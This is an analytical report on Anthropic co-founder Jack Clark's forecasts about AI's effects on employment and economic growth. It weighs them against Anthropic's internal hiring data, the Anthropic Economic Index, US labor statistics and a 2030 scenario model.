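# Jack Clark on AI's effects on jobs and the economy

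## Jack Clark's role and his forecasts for jobs

Jack Clark is an English former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. He heads its public-benefit work, which includes research on AI's effects on employment and growth, and he has discussed these effects at length in interviews since 2025. He expects AI systems to become extraordinarily capable very soon, but mostly expects employment to respond slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much grimmer forecasts about jobs, and Clark has publicly disagreed with them.

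Clark covered technology for The Register and then for Bloomberg, where he was the Google reporter. In his spare time there, he printed out AI research papers and graphed how well the systems recognized images or played Atari games, and he saw the same upward curve everywhere. In August 2016 he told a colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that he was quitting journalism because "AI is more important than anything else". He went on to be policy director at OpenAI and then head of policy at Anthropic, according to *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025). Weisenthal read the 2016 message back to him on the June 17, 2026 episode of the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

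By late March 2026 Clark had a new job running the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company that publishes on AI's economic and social effects. It employs economists (led by Peter McCrory), social scientists, lawyers and a team that studies whether models could help build weapons. Clark told the Odd Lots hosts that part of its role is to argue, on the world's behalf, for what Anthropic should study.

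### What he has predicted, and when

Clark was already bullish about the technology in March 2025, when he described in *5 questions for Jack Clark* an expectation that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually by late 2026 or early 2027. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded the same month, he explained why he was relatively bearish about AI-driven economic growth. These views are consistent only if something slows AI's spread from the laboratory into the economy. Most of what he has said about jobs since then depends on how long he thinks that delay will last.

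Clark gave his most detailed account on February 24, 2026, in *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. By then, AI agents, which use tools and work through a task on their own over time, were writing most of Anthropic's code. Klein asked whether Clark shared Amodei's view that AI might take over more than half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a couple of years. Without answering yes or no, Clark said that AI would touch the majority of those jobs, but that whether the jobs would actually change was "a much more subtle question". A few sentences later, he said that all of them would eventually change.

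Those remarks seem to conflict. A charitable reading is that Clark was sure that tasks would change, and that employers would want different things from new graduates, but unsure whether they would advertise fewer jobs. At that point, he saw only hints of a slowdown in graduate hiring in the data.

Klein then asked Clark to bet on whether the unemployment rate for college graduates would be higher or lower in three years, in early 2029. "I would guess it is higher, but not by much," Clark answered. He thought AI would upend the job market in some disciplines and hurt people who had trained in them. He also thought it would drive "pretty tremendous" growth across the economy, and that graduates would move into new kinds of work in large numbers. When pressed for examples, he suggested one-person businesses that use AI for tedious administrative work, and firms that specialize in contracts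 between different companies' AI agents.

"Not by much" describes an average, which can hide large rises in particular fields. Klein feared that unemployment among, say, marketing graduates might rise by 300 percent while the overall figure stayed unalarming. Suppose one graduate in twenty trained in such a field and its unemployment rate went from 4 percent to 16. The rate for all graduates would rise by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so Clark would win his bet even though newcomers to that profession were in serious trouble. Klein added that when job losses are this uneven, people tend to blame the victims for not having worked harder or gone to a better school. Clark conceded that the default outcome was "something like what you describe", though he called getting there a choice.

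Another reason he expected a mild result was that "things move slowly in the real economy outside Silicon Valley," as he told Klein. He said people too often treat software engineering as a proxy for everything else, though it is frequently a bad one. He thinks most organizations will move staff to work AI can't yet do, but those that are bad at moving people may end up laying them off. He acknowledged that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, and said people inside Anthropic worry about this.

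A month later Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, asked Clark about Amodei's full forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear and unemployment would rise as high as 20 percent, possibly within five years. This time Clark answered directly, "I don't agree with this," because he thinks the outcome is a choice. He added that, judging by the data he looks at, big changes in employment take a long time to filter through an economy.

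The second reason, about speed, is much better. It is a real disagreement with Amodei because it can turn out to be wrong. If employment adjusts over decades, 20 percent unemployment in five years won't happen, whatever anyone chooses. The first reason is weaker because an outcome that depends on choices can still be likely. People may choose badly or not choose at all, and Clark had told Klein only weeks earlier that the default was unpleasant. Amodei also said "could", and a warning about what could happen is compatible with the belief that governments can prevent it.

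Clark sounded more alarmed in *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an interview by Nick Gillespie that the libertarian magazine Reason published on June 24. The technology site The Decoder highlighted the passage on jobs in *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Clark said he "sort of" expected AI to produce more extreme scenarios than past ones. It might bring growth far above trend together with "a spike in unemployment that you typically only see during a recession". He said no government is ready for that combination. The combination would be unusual: in recessions, unemployment normally rises because output falls, and governments have built their responses around that pattern.

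By October, Clark was naming occupations, saying in Bangkok that call centers and customer service were already losing jobs to AI. Because this claim is about the present, it is easier to check than anything he said in the spring. It is also narrow, which fits his earlier description to Klein of heavy damage in particular lines of work.

### Has he changed his mind?

Clark's "not by much" in February is mostly consistent with the recession-level spike he described in June, because he was answering different questions. Klein asked him to bet on one group of people at one date. With Gillespie, he described an extreme that AI might produce across the whole workforce, and gave no date. Someone can think a small rise is the most likely outcome and still think a large one is likely enough to prepare for. In the Odd Lots episode, recorded a week before the Reason interview came out, Clark made both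 points within a couple of sentences, saying that he couldn't reconcile what he saw inside Anthropic "with the world staying normal for long" and that AI would take time to spread.

One part of his reasoning, about growth, does seem to have changed. In February he expected growth to create new jobs that graduates would find. In March he said growth would supply the money, but somebody would have to decide to spend it on creating jobs in fields such as teaching and nursing. By June he was describing a bad scenario in which growth and high unemployment arrive together and no government is prepared. On June 18, in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he also said he wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI research so that it could "absorb the societal changes". It is hard to say whether he now thinks the bad scenario is more probable than he did in February, since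 he put no probability on it in any of these conversations.

Clark's forecast is still lower than Amodei's. US unemployment peaked at about 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, so a spike of that sort would be about half of Amodei's upper figure. McCrory also differed from Amodei, arguing in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, described that argument as being in sharp tension with the chief executive's warnings. Amodei doesn't appear to have changed his view. On November 25, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported him warning that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

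### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Clark's growing unease seems to owe a lot to his own workplace. He went on paternity leave in November 2025, came back in February 2026, and found that "the entire company felt and worked differently". He told the Odd Lots hosts that the Institute looked into the change and found that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 through 2024. Output began to rise with the models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and then rose sharply. Some of his colleagues no longer program at all and instead direct many Claude agents. This surprised Clark, who had thought of himself as a pessimist about the technology, in the sense that he hadn't expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now".

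The surge caused Anthropic's continuous integration system, which automatically checks each code change and merges it into the main program, to fail. The system had not been built for eight times the traffic, and engineers turned to repairing it. Clark takes from this the general lesson that the slowest link in a chain of work limits what automation can achieve, an idea he had already outlined on The Ezra Klein Show as "O-ring automation". When a company automates one link, its people move to whichever is now slowest, improve it until a machine can do that too, and then move on.

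If he's right, automating one part of a firm raises the value of human work in the others, at least for a while. Klein suggested, and Clark confirmed, that Anthropic employed more people with software engineering skills than it had two years earlier, even as Claude wrote most of the code. Clark's view would help explain this.

It is also a reason to be careful with the eightfold figure. Code is an input to a product, and more of it means more to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026), a study by the company's own researchers, found that staff were closing more sales and processing more contracts as well as producing more code, so there are real gains. But it also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. We can't tell from this what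 eight times the code is worth, but it is probably worth a good deal less than eight times as much.

Clark told Klein in February that the value of senior people with good judgment was going up, while the value of junior people was "a bit more dubious". On Odd Lots in June, he described Anthropic's hiring pattern as a barbell. The company was hiring more people with long experience, because AI multiplies the effect of their ideas, and it was also hiring very young people who had grown up using the tools, though some teams were taking on "slightly fewer" young people than before. For a new team on AI and the rule of law, Clark had planned to recruit engineers first and legal scholars afterward, but he hired only the legal scholars because they could do much of the engineering with Claude.

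The October study makes "slightly fewer" look like an understatement. The junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27 percent to 9 since early 2025, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21 percent to 14, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The image of a barbell doesn't fit very well either, because new posts went mainly to the middle, senior and expert levels, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

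These figures are shares, however, and Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, then every 100 technical staff became 300, and the 21 juniors among them became 42. The figures therefore show juniors becoming a smaller share of the technical staff at a fast-growing company, and are not a count of jobs destroyed.

Two findings reported by 华尔街见闻 suggest that AI is the cause, although a company preparing to go public might want more experienced staff anyway. The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had cut hiring because of AI, though most managers reported no such cut.

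It is harder to know how far any of this applies to other employers. Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the economy, and Clark said in June that he thinks the rest of the economy will eventually see what he sees there. His own caution about software applies strongly here, because Anthropic's main product is code, and a computer can often test whether code works, which isn't true of a legal opinion or a marketing plan. Anthropic also developed alongside AI. Clark likes to compare the technology to electricity, which existing factories used for light bulbs but which transformed the economy only after a new generation of factories was designed around it. By that analogy, Anthropic is one of the new factories, while most people work in the old ones. McCrory added on the same podcast that at big firms, the information an AI system would need is often behind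 internal barriers or known only to employees who never wrote it down.

Clark has examples from outside the industry. He told Gillespie that Anthropic had helped the makers of Ozempic process and format clinical trial results in about a week instead of two months. He described the work as drudgery that nobody misses, but didn't say whether the company now needs fewer people.

Most of these differences suggest that other employers will change more slowly than Anthropic, but not that the change will be gentler when it comes. Anthropic could shift toward senior staff without cutting junior jobs because it was growing so quickly, and its example may therefore understate the losses at other firms. If a firm whose technical staff stayed at 100 made the same shift, it would go from 21 juniors to 14, losing a third of its junior jobs.

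Klein also raised the problem of where future senior people will come from. When he hires young journalists, he said, he is partly paying for what they will become. Clark answered that organizations would have to decide which human skills to preserve and teach them deliberately, perhaps as a guild does. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some shared this worry, fearing that they would lose the deeper technical competence they need to supervise AI.

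### The question of motive

Thompson found it peculiar that Anthropic would tell Americans its success might mean 20 percent unemployment. He compared the company with Henry Ford, who could have said accurately that the Model T would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths every decade, but didn't. The podcast version of the interview was titled *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway*.

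Other critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted in January that Anthropic stands to gain customers and investment if people believe its technology is revolutionary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers who spoke to the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the October staff study and its framing, when the company was expected to list its shares within weeks. This suspicion can be reconciled with Thompson's puzzle, because a forecast that frightens a graduate may appeal to an employer with a large payroll or to someone buying shares.

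In reply to Thompson, Clark said that technology companies used to promise their products would do only good, and that people stopped believing them after seeing the harms of social media alongside the benefits. He said nobody in the industry wants mass unemployment, but it would be "negligent" not to mention that things could go wrong. He gave this as the reason for the Institute, which is meant to share more of what Anthropic sees so that society can prepare. Thompson wasn't entirely satisfied and pointed to an NBC News poll in which AI's net favorability was minus 20, lower than that of any politician in the survey.

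The reply makes a reasonable case for candor, but it doesn't address the suspicion about investors, because a company can be candid and profit from it. The disagreement inside Anthropic is better evidence against pure salesmanship. A firm that only wanted to sound revolutionary would be unlikely to have its co-founder and its head of economics playing down the chief executive's most dramatic number. But a milder forecast could also help a company avoid a public backlash, so motive can't settle who is right. Clark seems to accept that outsiders shouldn't have to take his word for it. When Weisenthal asked whether AI researchers in San Francisco should decide what the public hears, he said no, and that the law should eventually require companies like his to disclose it.

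## What Claude usage and employment statistics show

Clark's sense that the world can't stay normal for long comes mostly from one unusual company, Anthropic. The company also gathers outside evidence by studying what its customers ask Claude to do. It publishes this evidence in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that match uses of Claude to the tasks that make up people's jobs. Clark co-wrote *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method. Anthropic's economists have since combined the Index with government employment statistics to look for job losses.

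### From conversations to occupations

For its March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February. They came from Claude.ai, the consumer website, and from the API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. To protect privacy, Claude reads the conversations instead of a person and writes a short summary of each one. Software then groups similar summaries together. Researchers can see a group, such as corporate financial analysis, and its size, but not anybody's accounts. Claude also matches this material to the closest tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks involved in about 800 occupations.

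The main task of data entry keyers, for example, is to read source documents and enter the data into a computer. If someone gives Claude a stack of scanned invoices and asks for a spreadsheet, Claude might summarize the request as extracting figures from invoices. The summary would join a group of similar requests, and Claude would match the group to the keyers' main task. The person asking could be a data entry keyer, an accountant or the owner of a bakery. The Index records that Claude did a keyer's task, but not whether a keyer used Claude or lost work to it.

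In a study published on March 5, 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced observed exposure, a measure that combines data on tasks into a figure for a whole occupation. A task counts only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, while tasks where it helps a person get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these weights across the occupation, according to how much working time each task takes.

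Data entry keyers have an exposure of 67 percent. For example, using invented time shares, they would reach that figure if they spent 60 percent of their time on typing that Claude can fully automate, 14 percent on checks that Claude helps with, and the rest on tasks people don't use Claude for, because the checks count half. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have no exposure.

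Observed exposure is usually far below what AI could do in theory. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed Claude use covered only 33 percent. A model could help authorize drug refills, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory hadn't seen anyone use Claude for this. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks may slow adoption. The gap roughly measures the delay on which Clark's forecasts depend.

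### The latest figures

The most recent Index report, which Anthropic published on June 26, 2026, found that 93 percent of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products led to an identifiable output. Explanations were the most common (17 percent), followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. About 35 percent of conversations on weekdays were personal rather than for work. That share rose to almost half on weekends, when people made fewer slide decks and more often asked medical questions or sought emotional support.

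Work use is also skewed toward computing tasks, which accounted for 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in February, although computing and mathematical occupations make up only about 4 percent of US jobs. But use has spread beyond programmers. Anthropic calculated that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of occupations.

The Index also sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task, either with a single instruction ("translate this document") or with a few corrections along the way. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it. The June report has no overall split, so the most recent figure is for February, when augmentation made up 53 percent of Claude.ai conversations, according to PPC Land. It had been 52 percent in November 2025.

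Some businesses build Claude into their software through its API, and in September 2025 Anthropic classed 77 percent of this use as automation. That share had fallen sharply by February, though PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows are classified.

The even split on Claude.ai suggests that people work with AI about as often as they hand work to it, but augmentation can also reduce employment. If Claude helps one analyst do the work of two, her employer may not hire the second. The chat figures are also becoming a worse guide to how people work. In June, Anthropic found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

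### Practicing for a steep line

Clark expects the Index to show more dramatic changes in the future. In the June Odd Lots interview, published by The Transcript Desk, he said he assumes the economy will at some point go through a "phase change", in which a jump in what AI can do leads to its sudden, rapid spread. Anthropic is practicing how to examine the data before that happens. Within a year or two, he expects to show a policymaker a graph on which the line for one industry or region has "suddenly become very steep", in the hope that the government will act.

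Earlier Index reports each relied on a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples conversations every day and can follow them hour by hour. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, people asked Claude about taxes eight times as often as on an average day in May. The surge was over two days later. If businesses suddenly began giving Claude a new kind of work, Anthropic could probably see it within days.

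The tax surge also shows that a steep rise in usage doesn't necessarily mean anyone is losing a job. To tell whether a rise reflects job losses, Clark's policymaker would need employment data, which arrive later and are much noisier. The public would also have to wait for the usage data. In mid-November, Anthropic's Index page had not changed since June 26, so an early warning could be nearly five months old by the time outsiders saw it.

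### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They checked whether the gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 percent with no exposure had changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. This design, called difference-in-differences, is useful because a recession that hit both groups equally would not change the gap.

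The gap barely moved. Unemployment among exposed workers rose very slightly relative to the others, but the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they would notice a relative rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. That rate is normally about 3 percent, so they would have seen it double, as the national rate did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. We can therefore be fairly confident that there was no hidden white-collar recession by early 2026. But they could have missed a rise of half a point, or a much larger one in a single occupation. Clark guessed that graduate unemployment would rise, "but not by much", and this method might miss a rise that small.

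### Fewer openings for young workers

Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people looking for their first job. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, and new graduates may not have one. Some graduates give up looking or go back to school, and then they don't count as unemployed.

So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how often workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Each month, about 2 percent started one in an unexposed occupation, and this rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 percent lower than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, but there was no such decline among workers over 25. (The chart originally had the labels for the two groups the wrong way round,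 which Anthropic corrected on March 8, according to TechInformed.)

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had already found something similar in much better data, records from the payroll company ADP. Payroll records show who is employed, so they avoid the errors people make when they answer surveys about job changes. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because employers hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

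Both studies show that young people are doing worse in exposed occupations. It's much harder to show that AI is the reason, and three other explanations came up in the Odd Lots interview.

Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, pointed out that there was a hiring boom in these same roles in 2021, and McCrory agreed that this could distort the results. If firms took on unusually many young programmers, a return to normal can look like a collapse. Using 2022 as the baseline makes the problem worse because it came so soon after the boom. The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, though, since a correction to the 2021 boom would probably have produced a visible gap before 2024.

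McCrory also mentioned a recent paper suggesting that remote work may be the real cause. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, and jobs that people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can help with, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported that their result held when they left out occupations suited to remote work. It also held when they left out technology firms, which is some evidence against the hiring-boom explanation.

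The last explanation is that hiring is weak everywhere. McCrory called this the largest labor market slowdown on record outside a recession. Employers added an average of only 31,000 jobs a month in the year before August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). When few people change jobs, few openings appear for newcomers. But young people kept starting jobs not exposed to AI at the same rate, so a general slowdown can't explain the gap unless it reduced office hiring especially sharply.

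More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, for which Nathan Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory drew on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reported that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves.

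These are Anthropic's own customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Companies may also credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even so, the interviews strengthen the case that AI is at least part of the cause, because neither remote work nor a boom five years ago explains why an executive would stop needing someone to write database queries. The interviews also match what Anthropic has found in its own hiring.

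### The labor market in late 2026

McCrory reviewed the evidence in a July essay. Lichtenberg reported that he had repeated the unemployment comparison with newer data and again found no deterioration among exposed workers. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, with roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory concluded that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labor market, although he acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed roles had softened over the past year. He did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher a year from now," or at least not because of AI.

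His main reason was that AI's abilities are still uneven. Claude doesn't handle every task in any O*NET occupation, and on complex work it still needs people to direct it and catch its mistakes. This is a good argument that whole occupations won't disappear, but a less convincing one that the number of jobs won't fall. If Claude did half the work of four people, each would still have tasks only a person could do, but the company might need only two of them. Whether it kept all four would depend on how much more work it could sell.

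The official unemployment rate has since moved in McCrory's favor, falling to 4.0 percent in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to a shrinking labor force, which had lost about 178,000 people in a month and a million over the year. People who stop looking for work lower the unemployment rate without anyone finding a job.

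Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, was more optimistic. He doubted that the labor force was really shrinking yet, and noted that unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025. The share of people of prime working age who had a job was unchanged at 80.7 percent, which makes it unlikely that large numbers of established workers are dropping out. But prime working age conventionally starts at 25, so this figure leaves out most of the people the two studies of young workers focus on.

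### What workers fear

In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 Claude users around the world about their hopes and fears. One-fifth voiced concern about economic displacement, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). McCrory said on Odd Lots that young workers were twice as likely as more senior ones to express concern about job loss. People in the most exposed quarter of occupations mentioned the threat to their own jobs three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

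Claude inferred people's occupations and worries from what they happened to mention, because the researchers didn't ask most of these questions directly. It could identify the career stage of only about half of them. Anthropic did ask directly in the survey of about 9,700 users it published in June. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, which is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US. Yet more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60 percent.

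These answers are not reliable forecasts. If more than a third of junior staff were likely to be out of work within a year, it would be hard to miss in the payroll data. People who use Claude constantly may be seeing an effect before it appears in the statistics, but their answers may also reflect the alarming headlines everyone reads.

### How well Clark's claims hold up

Clark's claims about the present are mostly modest, and the data mostly support them. In June he said early-career hiring was one of the only areas with even "slightly suggestive" signs of an effect from AI, and that those signs might have a broader cause. That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, but it looks a little too cautious after the November interviews.

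More than three years after ChatGPT's release, unemployment among exposed workers had hardly changed. This also fits Clark's view that employment responds slowly, but it would fit equally well if the effect were about to arrive suddenly, which is the possibility he is practicing for.

The line might also be flatter than the truth, because the Index covers only Claude and an occupation that relies on a competitor's model can look unexposed. Some workers in Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison group may therefore be feeling AI's effects too, which would hide part of the difference between the groups. Other errors could exaggerate the difference. Rainey notes that investment in AI is helping manufacturing employment to grow. If that investment creates jobs mainly for unexposed workers, exposed workers will look worse off by comparison even if nothing has happened to them. The unexposed group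 is an imperfect substitute for the same economy without AI, which nobody can observe.

Clark said in Bangkok in October that call centers and customer service were already losing jobs to AI, and this claim needs the most care. Customer service representatives are the second most exposed occupation, and businesses often use Claude to automate support for billing and payments. That shows AI is doing the tasks, but not that people are losing their jobs. US unemployment data show no sign of the losses, but may not capture them. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the companies in the November study were cutting back on contractors, especially offshore ones. A call center worker in Manila who loses her job to Claude won't appear in US unemployment data. Clark could well be right, but confirming it would take employment data from the countries that host the call centers.

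## How much Clark expects the economy to grow

Clark has been more willing to give numbers for growth than for jobs. On March 28, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. Clark's bear case was 3 percent a year and his bull case was "something like 5 percent", according to Conversations with Tyler. Even the bear case was well above the average rate at the time, which Cowen put at 2.2 percent. It was low only compared with the forecasts of 20 or 30 percent that Cowen said he heard all the time and considered absurd. Cowen himself expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year.

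### Why not 20 percent?

Clark expected AI to create a small but extremely fast-growing part of the economy. If that part made up a tenth of the economy and grew by 20 percent a year while everything else grew by 2 percent, total growth would be 3.8 percent, which is within his range. But after five years at those rates, the fast-growing part would be a fifth of the economy and total growth would be above 5 percent. So his forecast depends on how small that part is at the start and how many other industries join it.

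Clark thought healthcare would be slow to join, partly because of its rules on personal data. When his baby had a bump on the head, he would ask Claude for reassurance while dialing the advice nurse. But he couldn't give Claude's assessment to Kaiser Permanente, his healthcare provider, and he still had to talk to a person to get any prescription.

He was also skeptical about AI in the physical world, where he said researchers always run into "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts". Self-driving cars had looked very promising but then took a long, grinding effort to scale up. He had just read a paper on robot hands whose best success rate was 60 percent, and he said he wouldn't buy a robot butler that was 60 percent reliable at holding his baby.

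Clark told Cowen that he would be proved wrong if AI expanded physical production at a high compounding rate, for example by building and automating factories. He saw less than a 1 percent chance that AI would add nothing to growth. That outcome would take something like a war over Taiwan or the kind of regulation that held back nuclear power.

He also admitted that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress" and might be doing it again with these numbers. Given that record, he should probably raise his forecasts of what AI systems can do, but his growth forecast rests mainly on how slowly hospitals and factories change, and he didn't say he had been too pessimistic about that.

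### Adding up the minutes

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person about 90 minutes alone and that its help cut that time by about 80 percent.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the researchers gave more weight to savings on tasks that take up more of workers' time and in occupations that make up a larger share of the national payroll, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*.

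Suppose accountants earn 10 percent of all wages and spend a quarter of their time writing reports, which Claude makes 80 percent quicker. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of 2 percent of the economy's paid labor. Nurses earn 5 percent of wages and spend a tenth of their time on discharge notes, where Claude saves 60 percent. That adds only 0.3 percent, because most of a nurse's work is unaffected. If nobody else uses Claude, the total is 2.3 percent. Spread over the ten years it might take everyone to adopt it, that is a little over 0.2 of a percentage point a year. (Economists tend to use logarithms here, which count large savings for more, but the weighting works the same way.)

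According to TIME, the sum for the real economy was 1.1 percent annual growth in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Firms would also invest more to take advantage of AI, which would further raise output per hour. Dividing 1.1 by labor's 60 percent share of income gives the headline figure, an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth each year for a decade. Adding that to growth of 2.2 percent gives 4 percent, the middle of Clark's range.

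Anthropic said the 1.8-point estimate wasn't a prediction. It assumes AI stays at its late-2025 level, so better models could raise the figure. But there are good reasons to think it is too high. Claude estimated the time savings itself, people tend to bring it work it is good at, and a wrong answer can waste more time than it saves. Anthropic later cut the estimate to about 1.0 point after allowing for how reliably Claude completes tasks, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a vendor's blog post. That would put growth at 3.2 percent, barely above Clark's bear case. McCrory was still citing 1.8 points at Harvard in September 2026.

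### Three versions of 2030

That same month the Anthropic Institute published a much more elaborate model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy at the start of 2030. Clark isn't an author, but he helped originate the project and "provided direction throughout", according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model for the public.

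Korinek and colleagues begin with how much of the economy's work AI can do and how often people use it for that work. In their extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks and people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, so it is involved in 30 percent of the economy's work. The figure for mid-2026 is about 1.4 percent. They then make assumptions about how much AI raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

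| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP, in 2025 prices | about $33.5tn | $34.1tn | $36.3tn | $44.4tn |
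| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Their wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues, who include McCrory, assumed much smaller productivity gains than those in the 2025 study. If Claude cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, a worker can do five times as much of it. Korinek and colleagues relied instead on field trials and evidence from leading firms, and assumed that AI currently makes people 35 to 57 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for.

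Insurance clerks illustrate how the model produces unemployment. AI processes claims more cheaply, so insurers need fewer clerks. Wages fall too slowly to save all the jobs, so some clerks have to look for work that AI can't do, such as electrical work. Switching is hard, and much harder than normal in the extreme scenario. Demand for construction also rises as the economy gets richer, which pushes up the wages of people who can already do that work.

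These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure well yet. If office wages in the extreme scenario fell immediately to the level at which employers wanted to hire every office worker, unemployment among office workers would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If investors were slower to supply data centers and other capital, GDP would be about $41 trillion instead of $44.4 trillion, and the average wage would fall instead of rising.

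Even if the economy reaches $44.4 trillion, workers as a group gain almost nothing. Their 45.2 percent share would be worth about $20.1 trillion, roughly the same as the 60 percent they would get of a $33.5 trillion economy without AI. Nearly all of the extra $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Some workers still do very well, but office workers lose about as much as other workers gain.

### How Clark's forecast compares

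Four years of growth at 3 percent would raise US GDP from $30 trillion to about $33.8 trillion, and growth at 5 percent would raise it to about $36.5 trillion. These totals are close to those in the modest and substantial scenarios. Reaching $44.4 trillion would take growth of about 10 percent a year.

The match with the modest scenario is slightly weaker than it looks, because the economy is already somewhat larger than $30 trillion. Growth in that scenario is only 2.4 percent by 2030, below Clark's bear case, while growth in the substantial scenario is just above his bull case. His range was for about 2035, so slower growth in 2030 wouldn't prove it wrong.

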